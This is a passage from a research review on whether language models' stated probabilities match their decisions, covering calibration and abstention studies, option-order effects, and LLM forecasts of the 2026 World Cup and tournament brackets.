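A model can fail the information test even if its decision and stated probability reflect the same belief, because its stated probability for the same patient varies from run to run. A separate decision then adds information about that belief, just as a second reading from an unreliable thermometer adds information about the same temperature.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this variation by treating a belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1 that each of a model's answers reflects imperfectly. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts in separate conversations,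 three about how likely the event was and 13 requiring a yes-or-no decision that depended on it.

The probability P of a "yes" to decision prompt j depends on z as follows:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α_j + β_j log(z / (1 − z)), with β_j above zero.

The researchers estimated α_j and β_j from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

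For the strongest of the nine models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. These results suggest that a strong model's stated probability predicts its decisions well on this kind of question, though not that the probability is accurate.

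Some of the remaining disagreement arises because a model can reason differently in separate conversations. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason five times about each of 30 cases per domain, and sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in probabilities within a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. These differences in reasoning could explain part of the missing information in the medical tasks.

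### Stated probabilities that don't match choices

Sun and Zhang's study of nappy brands shows a much larger mismatch. GPT-4o played a shopper choosing between Huggies at 30 cents each and Pampers at prices from 25 to 40 cents, 1,000 times at each price. It nearly always chose Pampers when they were cheaper than Huggies, and about half the time when they cost 34 cents. When it was asked instead for the probability that it would buy Pampers, its answers averaged between 0.42 and 0.49 at every price.

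The question was about the model's own behaviour, though, not an outside event. The result shows that GPT-4o predicted its purchases badly, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model's forecast for a game would match its pick.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, avoided stated probabilities and estimated beliefs from a model's internal activations. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small text maze, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers trained classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key, from its activations. They inferred how much it valued each position from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is then

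(expected value of the best move under the estimated belief) − (expected value of the move the model made).

The gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move chosen. Over 3,194 decisions, it averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The moves became more consistent with the beliefs even though the beliefs became less precise. The classifiers identified the exact position in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13.1% after.

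The measured size of the gap depends on how well the researchers inferred the model's values. Their estimates predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of those values. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

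### Switching at the wrong probability

A model can base its choices on its probabilities and still apply the wrong loss. Smolin and Wilder tested this by expressing the same decision rule in three ways. For a 20% threshold, they told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet would win four points if the event happened and lose one if it didn't. The model's actual threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to say yes or no. Under the formula for P, this happens when log(z / (1 − z)) equals −α_j/β_j.

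The researchers compared actual and instructed thresholds for three models. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, followed the instructed thresholds most closely. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B departed further from them, and their thresholds depended on the wording. Models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. High concordance doesn't rule out a mismatch between actual and instructed thresholds, because the researchers estimated α_j separately for each prompt. For example, a model told to act at 20% can be perfectly predictable even if it always waits for 50%.

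Another way to isolate the loss is to supply the probabilities. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles such as a 70% chance of $100. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the choices that maximise expected payoff, while the correlations for leading conversational models were below 0.5. Conversational models also changed their choices much more than reasoning models did when the prompt replaced the probabilities with a list of past payoffs. Comparisons between versions of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes the difference. However, the gambles came from only three basic pairs, and correlation with payoff maximisation is a fair standard only if the model should be risk-neutral.

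In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned one point, declining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points, where λ ranged from 0.1 to 100. A model with confidence c earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average by answering, so it should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10 and 99% when λ is 100.

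The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the researchers applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence, which raised the average score of each of the ten models listed when the penalty was 10 or more. For example, GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

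Even so, all ten scores stayed below zero, so every model would have done better by declining every question. The correct threshold didn't help enough because the models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 50 percentage points. These models therefore overstated their confidence and also failed to apply the correct threshold to it. The experiment can't fully separate models that misapplied the loss from models that didn't base their choices on their confidence, because a model that always answers behaves the same way in either case.

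The results differ from those for GPT-5.6 Terra, which roughly followed its instructed thresholds. GPT-5.6 Terra is a newer model, which may explain the difference, but so may the tasks. Declining an exam question goes against the usual incentives, unlike recommending against a medical test, which is an ordinary answer. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help.

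### Confidence in the selected option

Forced-choice tests can also check the probabilities themselves. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. The models had to choose one option and state the probability that it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (average squared errors), at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

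Five models did worse than random guessing with a stated probability of 25%, which scores 0.1875 on average. Doing worse doesn't by itself show miscalibration, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, was almost certainly miscalibrated.

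Some models were underconfident. One set of questions had answers that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Several models stated a 25% chance of being right on these but were right considerably more often.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 mostly older models, whose confidence in their favoured option averaged 88% while their accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions, such as logic problems from the American law school admission test, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. The researchers counted the option with the highest stated probability as the model's answer, so they tested the probabilities but not whether a model would choose a different option.

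They also asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was close enough, then calculated the true probability from American life tables. When "close enough" meant within a year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. Across all levels of difficulty, reasoning models stated an average of 53.5%, compared with a true figure of 54.2%, while conversational models stated 66.5%, compared with a true figure of 52.8%.

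*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers when they appeared in the model's own message and when they appeared in the user's. The models were more confident in answers that seemed to be their own, so a probability that a model states after choosing an option may be too high.

Post-training is part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* summarises evidence that instruction tuning worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions, as it does with freely worded answers. Training on human preferences also worsens it, even when accuracy improves. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration too, because it rewards right answers without penalising guesses. Adding a reward for accurate stated confidence improved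 calibration and kept accuracy high, so training models to answer doesn't have to harm calibration.

### Adding and removing "I don't know"

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic questions with and without an "Unknown" option. Adding the option lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. When the researchers asked the questions that the models had answered with "Unknown" again without that option, the models got about 66% right. The researchers conclude that the models could answer these questions and that the abstentions reflect a bias.

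The figures are also consistent with the models having some real uncertainty. Without the extra option, the models got about 79% of all the questions right, so the ones they had declined were harder than average. Declining a question with a 66% chance of success is a mistake if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, but not if the penalty is three times the reward.

There is better evidence that the format matters. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect, and in one reply the model said it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The option's meaning was also ambiguous. For some items in the question collections, "Unknown" is the official answer because the premises don't settle the question, although the researchers left these items out of the main test. When asked why they had abstained, the models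 said in at least 94.6% of cases that the question was unanswerable, not that they were unable to answer it. Their abstentions may therefore have been false claims about the question rather than expressions of uncertainty.

On four-option questions, adding "Unknown" changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points. On true-or-false questions, the effect grew with difficulty, was smaller in larger models and appeared with instruction tuning.

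Abstentions were more informative in another setting. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer from retrieved documents and to decline when they didn't contain the answer. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the model got 10.9% right, compared with 53.8% of those it hadn't declined, so forcing a choice there would mostly add errors.

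*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures models' confidence separately from their decisions to abstain. Models first answer 1,000 four-option questions without being able to decline, so the offer of abstention can't affect their measured confidence. The researchers then use that confidence to predict when the same models decline in later rounds.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, warned the models that this could happen and deducted one point for each wrong choice. On questions that each model had reliably solved before, Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose one of the remaining options 9.1% of the time, GPT-5-mini 12.8% and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%.

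A model's confidence may not show that every listed option is wrong. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models built to choose from a list and report probabilities, including JEV. When the list had no correct option, their average confidence in the one they chose was between 0.49 and 0.87. If the probabilities of the listed options have to add up to 1, a high probability means only that one option looks better than the others. When the list included "none of the above", the models selected it at least 93% of the time if the wrong options were random, but only 7% to 37% of the time on legal cases with plausible wrong options.

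### Option order and answer format

Option order affects multiple-choice answers as well as comparisons between pairs, and the size of the effect varies widely. *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions* (2026) found that reversing the list changed 3.5% to 36% of answers about images on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU. Order affects stronger models less. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose among five randomly ordered responses to nuclear crises, picking the first 22.1% of the time and the second 18.8%. An unbiased model would pick each 20% of the time. The bias was small but statistically clear across 29,580 answers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found no clear preference for the first option in the strongest models it tested on questions about videos. Ge and colleagues found that the order of two gambles strongly affected conversational models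 but barely affected reasoning models.

Averages can hide changes in individual answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the options through every position on a test of social bias. The model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the items when only the positions changed. These switches nearly cancelled out, so the overall abstention rate measured with one fixed order was off by only 0.21 percentage points.

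Structured answers can have many candidates, which makes position bias in long lists a greater risk. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favoured early positions more as the list grew, and their choices were still heavily concentrated near the front at 160 options. Reversing the numbers attached to the options didn't remove the pattern, so the models were responding to position, not to low numbers.

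Offering options raises accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) gave six chatbots the same questions about recent news with five options and with none. They got 86.9% right with options and about 70% to 71% without. Lucky guesses explain only part of the gap, because a chatbot that knew 70.5% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would get about 76% right. The options probably also helped the chatbots recognise answers or rule out alternatives, and the graders may have rejected some acceptable free responses.

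Sometimes the free response fails because the model answers a different question. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested models trained to interpret another model's internal activations. The models had to identify a secret word from 20 candidates. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates, and many gave words like "secret" or "password". On the same samples, when the models were limited to the 20 candidates, they chose the right word in a third to a half of cases. These forced choices were also well calibrated without adjustment.

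Format also affects measured calibration. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) found that calibration error generally fell as the number of options rose, up to about 15 or 20. Two tests that seemed to give different results gave nearly the same ones when they had equal numbers of options. Kim and Kang's earlier results showed that the prompt strongly affects token probabilities, but they found a smaller effect with multiple choice. Changing the prompt shifted calibration error by 0.071 on average, or by 0.027 when Qwen3.5-9B was excluded. Format can also change the choice itself. When Sun and Zhang required a one-word answer, GPT-4o's choice of nappies switched more sharply as the price changed.

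### From yes-or-no questions to whole brackets

The studies by Yamin and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder cover one yes-or-no fact at a time. A bracket or ranking requires many linked probabilities and a single answer that follows the rules, and neither study tests whether a model can turn those probabilities into such an answer.

Yamin and colleagues also asked models for probabilities that should be consistent with each other. For example, suppose half of a group of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 40% for smokers and 20% for the others. The risk for a patient whose smoking status is unknown must then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 30%. The models' answers usually broke this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so sensible decisions about single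 patients don't guarantee coherent probabilities for related events.

A researcher could use the tournament between X, Y and Z as a direct test. The model would get the probabilities for each possible game and submit one entry with the final worth one point, then another with it worth two. The best entry is Y to win the semi-final and Z the title under the first scoring, and X to win both under the second. A model that picks Y and Z both times has ignored the change in scoring. One that picks Y for the semi-final and X for the title has submitted an invalid entry, because X can't win the title after losing the semi-final. The researcher should also measure how many expected points each entry gives up, as the maze study did with moves, because some wrong entries lose far fewer points than others.

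Testing a model against its own probabilities is harder. The researcher would ask the model, in separate conversations, for each team's chance of winning each game, use the dynamic program to find the best bracket, and compare it with the bracket the model submits. If the model's separate answers don't come from one joint distribution, different sets of questions can lead to different best brackets, and the submitted bracket may match one but not another.

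## Language models forecasting a whole tournament

In the summer of 2026, several research groups tested language models on the men's football World Cup, mostly by asking about one match at a time. In *AI World Cup 2026*, Shianifar and Faiud (2026) instead asked ten AI assistants to forecast the whole tournament before it began. Each assistant made one forecast from the same prompt and data, in a fixed format that a program could read.

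The tournament had 12 groups of four teams. The top two in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advanced to a 32-team knockout bracket. A forecast had to include the scores of all 72 group matches, the order of every group and a complete bracket.

| Part of the forecast | Points |
|---|---|
| Group match | 5 for the exact score, 3 for the right outcome (win, draw or loss), 2 for the right winner, 1 for the right goal difference |
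| Group table | 5 for the group winner, 5 for the right top two in either order, 3 for each correct qualifier, 2 for each team in its exact place |
| Each team correctly placed in a knockout round | 2 for the last 32, 4 for the last 16, 6 for the quarter-finals, 8 for the semi-finals, 12 for the final |
| Final places | 20 for the champion, 10 for the runner-up, 8 for third, 5 for fourth |

A perfect bracket earns 275 knockout points. These points are additive, so the best bracket depends only on each team's chance of reaching each round and of finishing in each of the top four places.

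| Assistant | Group outcomes right, out of 72 | Group-match points | Group-table points | Knockout points | Total | Champion picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 42 | 254 | 248 | 242 | 744 | Spain |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 261 | 264 | 192 | 717 | Brazil |
| Gemini | 44 | 259 | 248 | 192 | 699 | France |
| Qwen 3.7 | 42 | 270 | 221 | 196 | 687 | Argentina |
| DeepSeek | 42 | 247 | 246 | 106 | 599 | Brazil |
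| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 268 | 255 | 68 | 591 | Argentina |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 43 | 246 | 248 | 74 | 568 | France |
| Perplexity | 42 | 257 | 257 | 38 | 552 | Brazil |
| Perplexity Pro | 42 | 270 | 260 | 0 | 530 | Brazil |
| Grok | 42 | 257 | 239 | 0 | 496 | France |

GPT-5.5 Thinking came first and was the only assistant to pick Spain to win, which it did by beating Argentina 1–0 in the final. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most group outcomes right but came sixth. Across the ten entries, total score correlated at 0.986 with knockout points and only 0.055 with group-match points. Shianifar and Faiud suggest that forecasting a whole tournament takes a different ability from predicting single matches, but they warn that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring.

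### Knockout scores that look too low

Perplexity Pro and Grok have no knockout points, which is impossible for a complete bracket under the published rule. A bracket names 32 of the 48 teams for the first knockout round. Only 16 teams fail to qualify, so at least 16 of the names must be right, which earns 32 points. Perplexity Pro's champion pick, Brazil, reached the last 16 and adds 4 points, so its score should have been at least 36. Grok's champion pick, France, reached the semi-finals and adds 18, so its score should have been at least 50.

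The knockout scores for Perplexity and Claude also look too low. Perplexity's group tables earned 257 of a possible 312 points, a loss of 55. Leaving out a team that finished in the top two of its group loses at least 12 points, and leaving out a third-placed qualifier loses at least 3. Perplexity therefore left out at most ten qualifiers: the eight third-placed teams and two others. If its bracket used the teams from its own tables, it had at least 22 qualifiers right, worth 44 points. Brazil's place in the last 16 adds 4, for a minimum of 48, but Perplexity's knockout score was 38. The same calculation gives Claude at least 74 points, but it scored 68.

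The low scores look even stranger beside the results of *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), which collected complete brackets from 13 systems before the tournament. All 13 named France, Spain, Brazil and Argentina as semi-finalists, and only Brazil was wrong. Under the AI World Cup rule, each of these brackets would earn at least 86 points: 60 for the three correct semi-finalists and 26 for 13 other qualifiers. Half of the AI World Cup entries scored less than that.

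Shianifar and Faiud don't explain the zeros. They checked that each entry's points add up to its total, but they don't report checking the points against the brackets. According to the public results file, every assistant made a prediction for all 104 matches, so the two brackets don't seem to be missing altogether. The scoring program may have applied a stricter rule than the published one. Shianifar and Faiud recommend giving credit for correctly predicting that a team reaches a round, regardless of its opponents, which the published formula already does. If the program also required the right opponents, a complete bracket could score zero, but then GPT-5.5 Thinking's 242 points out of 275 would be astonishingly high.

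Partly unreadable brackets would fit the scores better, since four assistants have at least 192 knockout points and the other six have at most 106. The results file doesn't show whether this happened, because it contains totals and champions but not the picks for each round. Rescoring the assistants' raw replies, which the project also published, would settle it.

### What the correlations show

Without the two zero entries, the main correlation falls only from 0.986 to 0.984, but the correlation with group-match points rises from 0.055 to 0.30. Ten entries are too few to establish much about a weak relationship.

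The main correlation is high because knockout points are part of the total and vary far more than the rest. Their standard deviation is 88.65 points, compared with 14.62 for all the group-stage points together. If the two parts were completely unrelated, the correlation between knockout points and the total would be

88.65 / √(88.65² + 14.62²) = 0.987.

The reported figure therefore describes the spread of the scores and isn't evidence of a separate skill. The correlation between knockout and group-stage points is more informative. It is −0.22 for all ten entries and −0.14 without the zeros, and neither is distinguishable from zero with so few entries.

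Faulty scoring may also explain part of the spread. Perplexity Pro had the most points before the knockout stage (530) but finished ninth. If it had earned 192 knockout points, as GPT-5.5 and Gemini each did, it would have come second.

### One forecast each, and no baseline

The same assistant might have given a very different forecast a second time. GPT-5.5 picked Brazil in the AI World Cup, but LMU Munich's *FIFA World Cup* (2026), an announcement of a separate study, reported that GPT-5.5 predicted Spain would win. The ten entries picked four different champions, so one correct pick is weak evidence of skill. Without the 20-point bonus for picking the champion, GPT-5.5 Thinking would still have led, but by only 7 points.

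The study also had no baseline, such as always picking the bookmakers' favourite. *WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) calculated this baseline for its own test of six models. The favourite won 46 of the 72 group matches (63.9%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best assistant in the AI World Cup, also predicted 46 outcomes correctly. However, the odds came from just before each match, while the assistants had to forecast weeks ahead.

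Wang, Bian and colleagues also showed how much a ranking can depend on the scoring. They scored the same predictions in five ways, for example by counting only the second half of the tournament or by giving every match day equal weight, and three different models came first depending on the method.

### Probabilities for one match at a time

Other researchers asked for probabilities before each match, so a model's beliefs can be assessed separately from its picks. They scored the probabilities of three results after 90 minutes: a win for the first team, a draw and a win for the second. The Brier score for one match is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the actual result, coded as 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the other two. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.67.

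For example, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, with 25% for a draw and 20% for Norway. Norway won, so the model's score was 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.8² = 1.005. If Brazil had won, the score would have been 0.45² + 0.25² + 0.2² = 0.305. Over many matches, a forecaster gets the best expected average score by stating the probabilities it believes.

This forecast comes from WC2026-Agents, a benchmark that Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) describe in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. About a day before each of the 104 matches, four models searched the web and gave probabilities, and they could bet up to $100 of virtual money. Ding and colleagues used the Brier score and log loss to compare the models' probabilities with those calculated from betting odds.

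| Forecaster | Brier score | Log loss | Most likely outcome correct | Return on money bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting market | 0.4688 | 0.807 | 68.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 0.806 | 66.4% | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 0.803 | 68.3% | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.4729 | 0.814 | 68.3% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 0.820 | 65.4% | +3.7% |

No model beat the market's Brier score over the whole tournament, but the best came within 0.002 of it. Claude and Grok were slightly ahead of the market on log loss, and three of the four models were slightly ahead on Brier score in the knockout stage. The models gave the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches.

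Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) also found in *LLM-SoccerArena* that the best model forecast about as well as the betting market. They collected 8,736 forecasts from seven models, varying whether the model could search the web, how long before the match it made its forecast, and whether it gave a score or probabilities first. With web search, two hours before kick-off, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.497, compared with 0.498 for the closing odds, a difference far too small to favour either. Allowing web search improved the average Brier score by 0.023, while the differences between models were not statistically significant.

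These scores are comparable only within a study. On the same 104 matches, the market scored 0.469 in one study and 0.498 in the other, a difference much larger than the one between the market and most of the models. Ding and colleagues used opening odds for the knockout stage, while Schröder and colleagues used closing odds throughout. The recorded results may also differ, since Wang, Bian and colleagues counted 27 draws after 90 minutes and the draw rate that Schröder and colleagues report implies 29.

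The best of the 13 systems that Wang, Gui and colleagues tested got 70.7% of outcomes right, compared with 69.7% for the most popular picks in a group of football fans and 68.3% for a bookmaker's favourites. These figures cover slightly different sets of matches.

The AI World Cup assistants gave only one confidence figure per group-stage match, averaging 66.7%. They got 59.7% of outcomes and 10.1% of exact scores right, so the size of their overconfidence depends on which of these the figure referred to. The assistants with higher average confidence weren't more accurate, but we can't tell from ten averages whether each assistant was more confident about the matches it got right. Schröder and colleagues compared forecasts made by the same model under the same conditions and found that accuracy rose from 49.8% in the least confident group to 73.1% in the most confident.

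### Picks that look biased but may be sensible

The models that Wang, Bian and colleagues tested each predicted between 8 and 14 draws, far below the 27 that occurred. The researchers describe this as a shared reluctance to predict draws, but the number of draw predictions can't show a bias unless it is compared with the models' probabilities. Suppose every match has a 26% chance of a draw and one team is always more likely than that to win. On average, about 27 of 104 matches would then end in draws, but a forecaster who wants to get as many outcomes right as possible should predict none.

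A predicted score can also imply a different result from the most likely one. Suppose the home team has a 0.45 probability of winning, including 0.22 for winning by exactly one goal, and a draw has probability 0.28. The most likely exact score is 1–1, at 0.13, followed by a 1–0 home win at 0.11. Under the AI World Cup rule, predicting 1–1 earns 5 × 0.13 + 4 × 0.28 = 1.77 points on average, while predicting 1–0 earns 5 × 0.11 + 5 × 0.45 + 0.22 = 3.02. The less likely score is the better pick because most of the points are for naming the winner.

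In LLM-SoccerArena, the predicted score matched the most likely outcome in 62% to 84% of forecasts, depending on the conditions. Schröder and colleagues rightly don't treat the rest as errors. The order of the questions also changed the picks. When the models gave probabilities before the score, they predicted draws four percentage points more often, even though the average probability they gave to a draw fell slightly and the Brier score hardly changed. A model can therefore make different picks from nearly the same beliefs.

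The bets in WC2026-Agents show a larger gap. A bettor should expect a profit only if they think the outcome is more likely than the odds imply. The bookmakers' margin averaged about 5%, so any bet would have an expected loss if the model's probabilities matched the market's. All four models' probabilities followed the market closely, but Grok bet on all 104 matches and Gemini on 103. Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence in the pick but only 0.13 with how far its probability exceeded the market's, though that difference is what should make a bet attractive.

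Grok still had the highest return, because favourites won more often than the odds implied. Betting $100 on every favourite would also have returned about 10%. Profits from one tournament are weak evidence of whether the bets were well chosen.

### From single matches to valid brackets

A model also has to keep a bracket consistent. Axios' *Getting AI to pick your March Madness bracket is harder than it seems* (2025) reported that many chatbot brackets for the American college basketball tournament looked plausible but contained impossible matchups. The chatbots that Axios entered in its women's tournament pool finished below most of the human entrants, according to *AI still needs to up its March Madness game* (2025). A year later, Axios' *AI is ready to help you fill out your March Madness bracket* (2026) reported that all the major chatbots could fill in a bracket.

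Validity was still a problem for the more complicated World Cup format. *Forecasting the FIFA World Cup 2026 with Large Language Models* (2026) tested many models on group tables, knockout brackets and final places. OpenAI's models scored 58.5 for structural validity in the baseline comparison and 90.9 as agents with web access. A second group of models improved from 53.4 to 97.0 with web access. Access to the official draw might explain part of the gain, because a model that gets the groups wrong will produce an invalid bracket however well it predicts matches.

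A valid bracket can still have the right teams in the wrong places. Wang, Gui and colleagues had each system predict the group matches, used a program to work out who qualified, and then asked the system to complete the bracket. The systems scored 83 to 89 out of 100 for the order of the groups, but 11 of the 13 scored 15 to 20 for exact knockout pairings. Two versions of Claude Opus 4.7, the only systems to predict the Spain–Argentina final, scored about 70. Much of their lead comes from the weighting, because the pairing score gives the final 16 times the weight of the first knockout round.

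### Separating poor probabilities from poor selection

A low bracket score can mean that the model misjudged the teams, or that it judged them well but turned its beliefs into picks badly. Researchers could separate the two by extending the test outlined earlier, which compares the bracket a model writes with the best one the dynamic program finds from the model's probabilities. They should ask the model for the probability that each team would beat every other team, and give it the scoring rule before it writes its bracket. They should then calculate the expected scores of both brackets twice, first under the model's probabilities and then under a more reliable set, such as one based on betting odds.

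The tournament between X, Y and Z shows what the comparison would measure. Suppose the original probabilities are reliable and the final is worth two points. The model gives Y a 0.7 probability of beating X instead of 0.55, but its probabilities for the other games match the original ones. It writes a bracket in which Y wins both games.

| Bracket | Expected points under the model's probabilities | Expected points under the reliable probabilities |
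|---|---|---|
| X wins both games (best under the reliable probabilities) | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Y wins the semi-final, Z the title (best under the model's probabilities) | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Y wins both games (written by the model) | 1.40 | 1.10 |

The written bracket scores 0.16 points less than the best one. The model's wrong probability accounts for 0.07 points of the gap (1.26 minus 1.19), and its poor selection accounts for the other 0.09.

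The computed bracket never has a lower expected score than the written one under the model's stated probabilities. It can have a lower expected score under the reliable probabilities if the model, when writing a bracket, considers something that its stated probabilities leave out, as some models did in medical decisions. The model must be told the scoring rule, because otherwise it might choose a bracket that suits a different rule.

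Asking for one probability per pair of teams avoids incoherent answers. If each result is independent of earlier ones, these probabilities always define a valid joint distribution, whereas separately stated title chances might not add up to 1. By comparing expected scores, the researchers also avoid waiting for results or relying on one tournament's luck. They would still need several brackets and sets of probabilities from each model, because both vary from run to run.

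No published study appears to have made this comparison, although several have collected some of the data it needs. Wang, Gui and colleagues have both brackets and match probabilities, but the brackets date from before the tournament and the probabilities from the day before each match. They also have no probabilities for matches that were never played.

College basketball would be the easiest place to start because the draw is fixed in advance. In the World Cup, a team's place in the bracket depends on its group, so a program would have to choose the group tables and knockout picks together. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) have already built most of the necessary material for *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. In that study of which assumptions make a model's forecasts disagree, models forecast 59 games of the 2026 men's tournament nine times each, using written reports on 62 teams.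 The same reports could be used for any of the 1,891 possible pairings. Forecasting each pairing nine times would take about 17,000 replies per model. The model would then only have to write some brackets from the same reports.

The public data from LLM-SoccerArena allow a smaller test of whether models' picks match their stated probabilities. Before the World Cup, seven models gave every team's chance of winning the title and of reaching the semi-finals, along with their final picks, under four conditions each. Of the 28 forecasts, 18 picked France as champion and five picked Spain, and ten named all four semi-finalists. Schröder and colleagues scored the picks and the probabilities separately but don't report whether they matched. The champion pick should be the team with the highest stated chance of winning the title, and the semi-final picks should be the four teams with the highest chances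 of getting that far, unless the draw prevents them from all doing so. In some forecasts, the semi-final probabilities didn't add up to four, as they must when exactly four teams qualify, but the teams could still be ranked by probability and compared with the picks.

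## What to answer when nobody has said how errors count

Most people who ask for a forecast never explain how they will count errors, unlike a bracket pool, which publishes its scoring rule. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that such a request is incomplete. The person asking should either disclose the loss in advance, so that the forecaster can find the answer with the lowest expected loss, or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the median, and then score the forecast with a loss whose expected value is minimised by that quantity.

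His example is the daily value of a volatile asset. The value is the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance σ², so it is usually small and occasionally very large. Even a forecaster who knows this distribution exactly has a different best forecast under each of four common losses.

| Loss | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Squared error | σ² (the mean) |
| Absolute error | 0.455σ² (the median) |
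| Absolute error divided by the outcome | As close to zero as possible |
| Absolute error divided by the forecast | 2.366σ² |

The third loss favours tiny forecasts because a forecast near zero is never more than 100% out, while a larger one can be thousands of per cent too high when the asset is worth almost nothing. The fourth favours high forecasts because they increase the number the error is divided by.

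Gneiting simulated 100,000 days and compared three forecasters using four loss functions. A statistician predicted the true mean each day, an optimist always predicted 5 and a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, but the optimist did best on one of the other losses and the pessimist did best on the remaining two. When the statistician instead gave the best forecast for each loss, she beat both rivals on all four.

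The same applies to structured answers. "Rank these candidates" is an incomplete request, but if the request is "give the order that gets the most pairs right", the answer is the Kemeny ranking.

### What a reader can infer from one answer

When a request names neither a loss nor a quantity, the reader has to guess which quantity the forecaster reported. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, for example, asks people what they believe their annual earnings will be in four months, without specifying a mean, median or mode. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) compared nearly 4,000 answers with what people later earned. The errors were inconsistent with rational forecasts of the mean or the median but consistent with rational forecasts of the mode. Forecasts of American economic growth by the Federal Reserve's staff were consistent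 with the mean but not with the median or the mode. A reader who took both sets of forecasts as means would misread the income survey.

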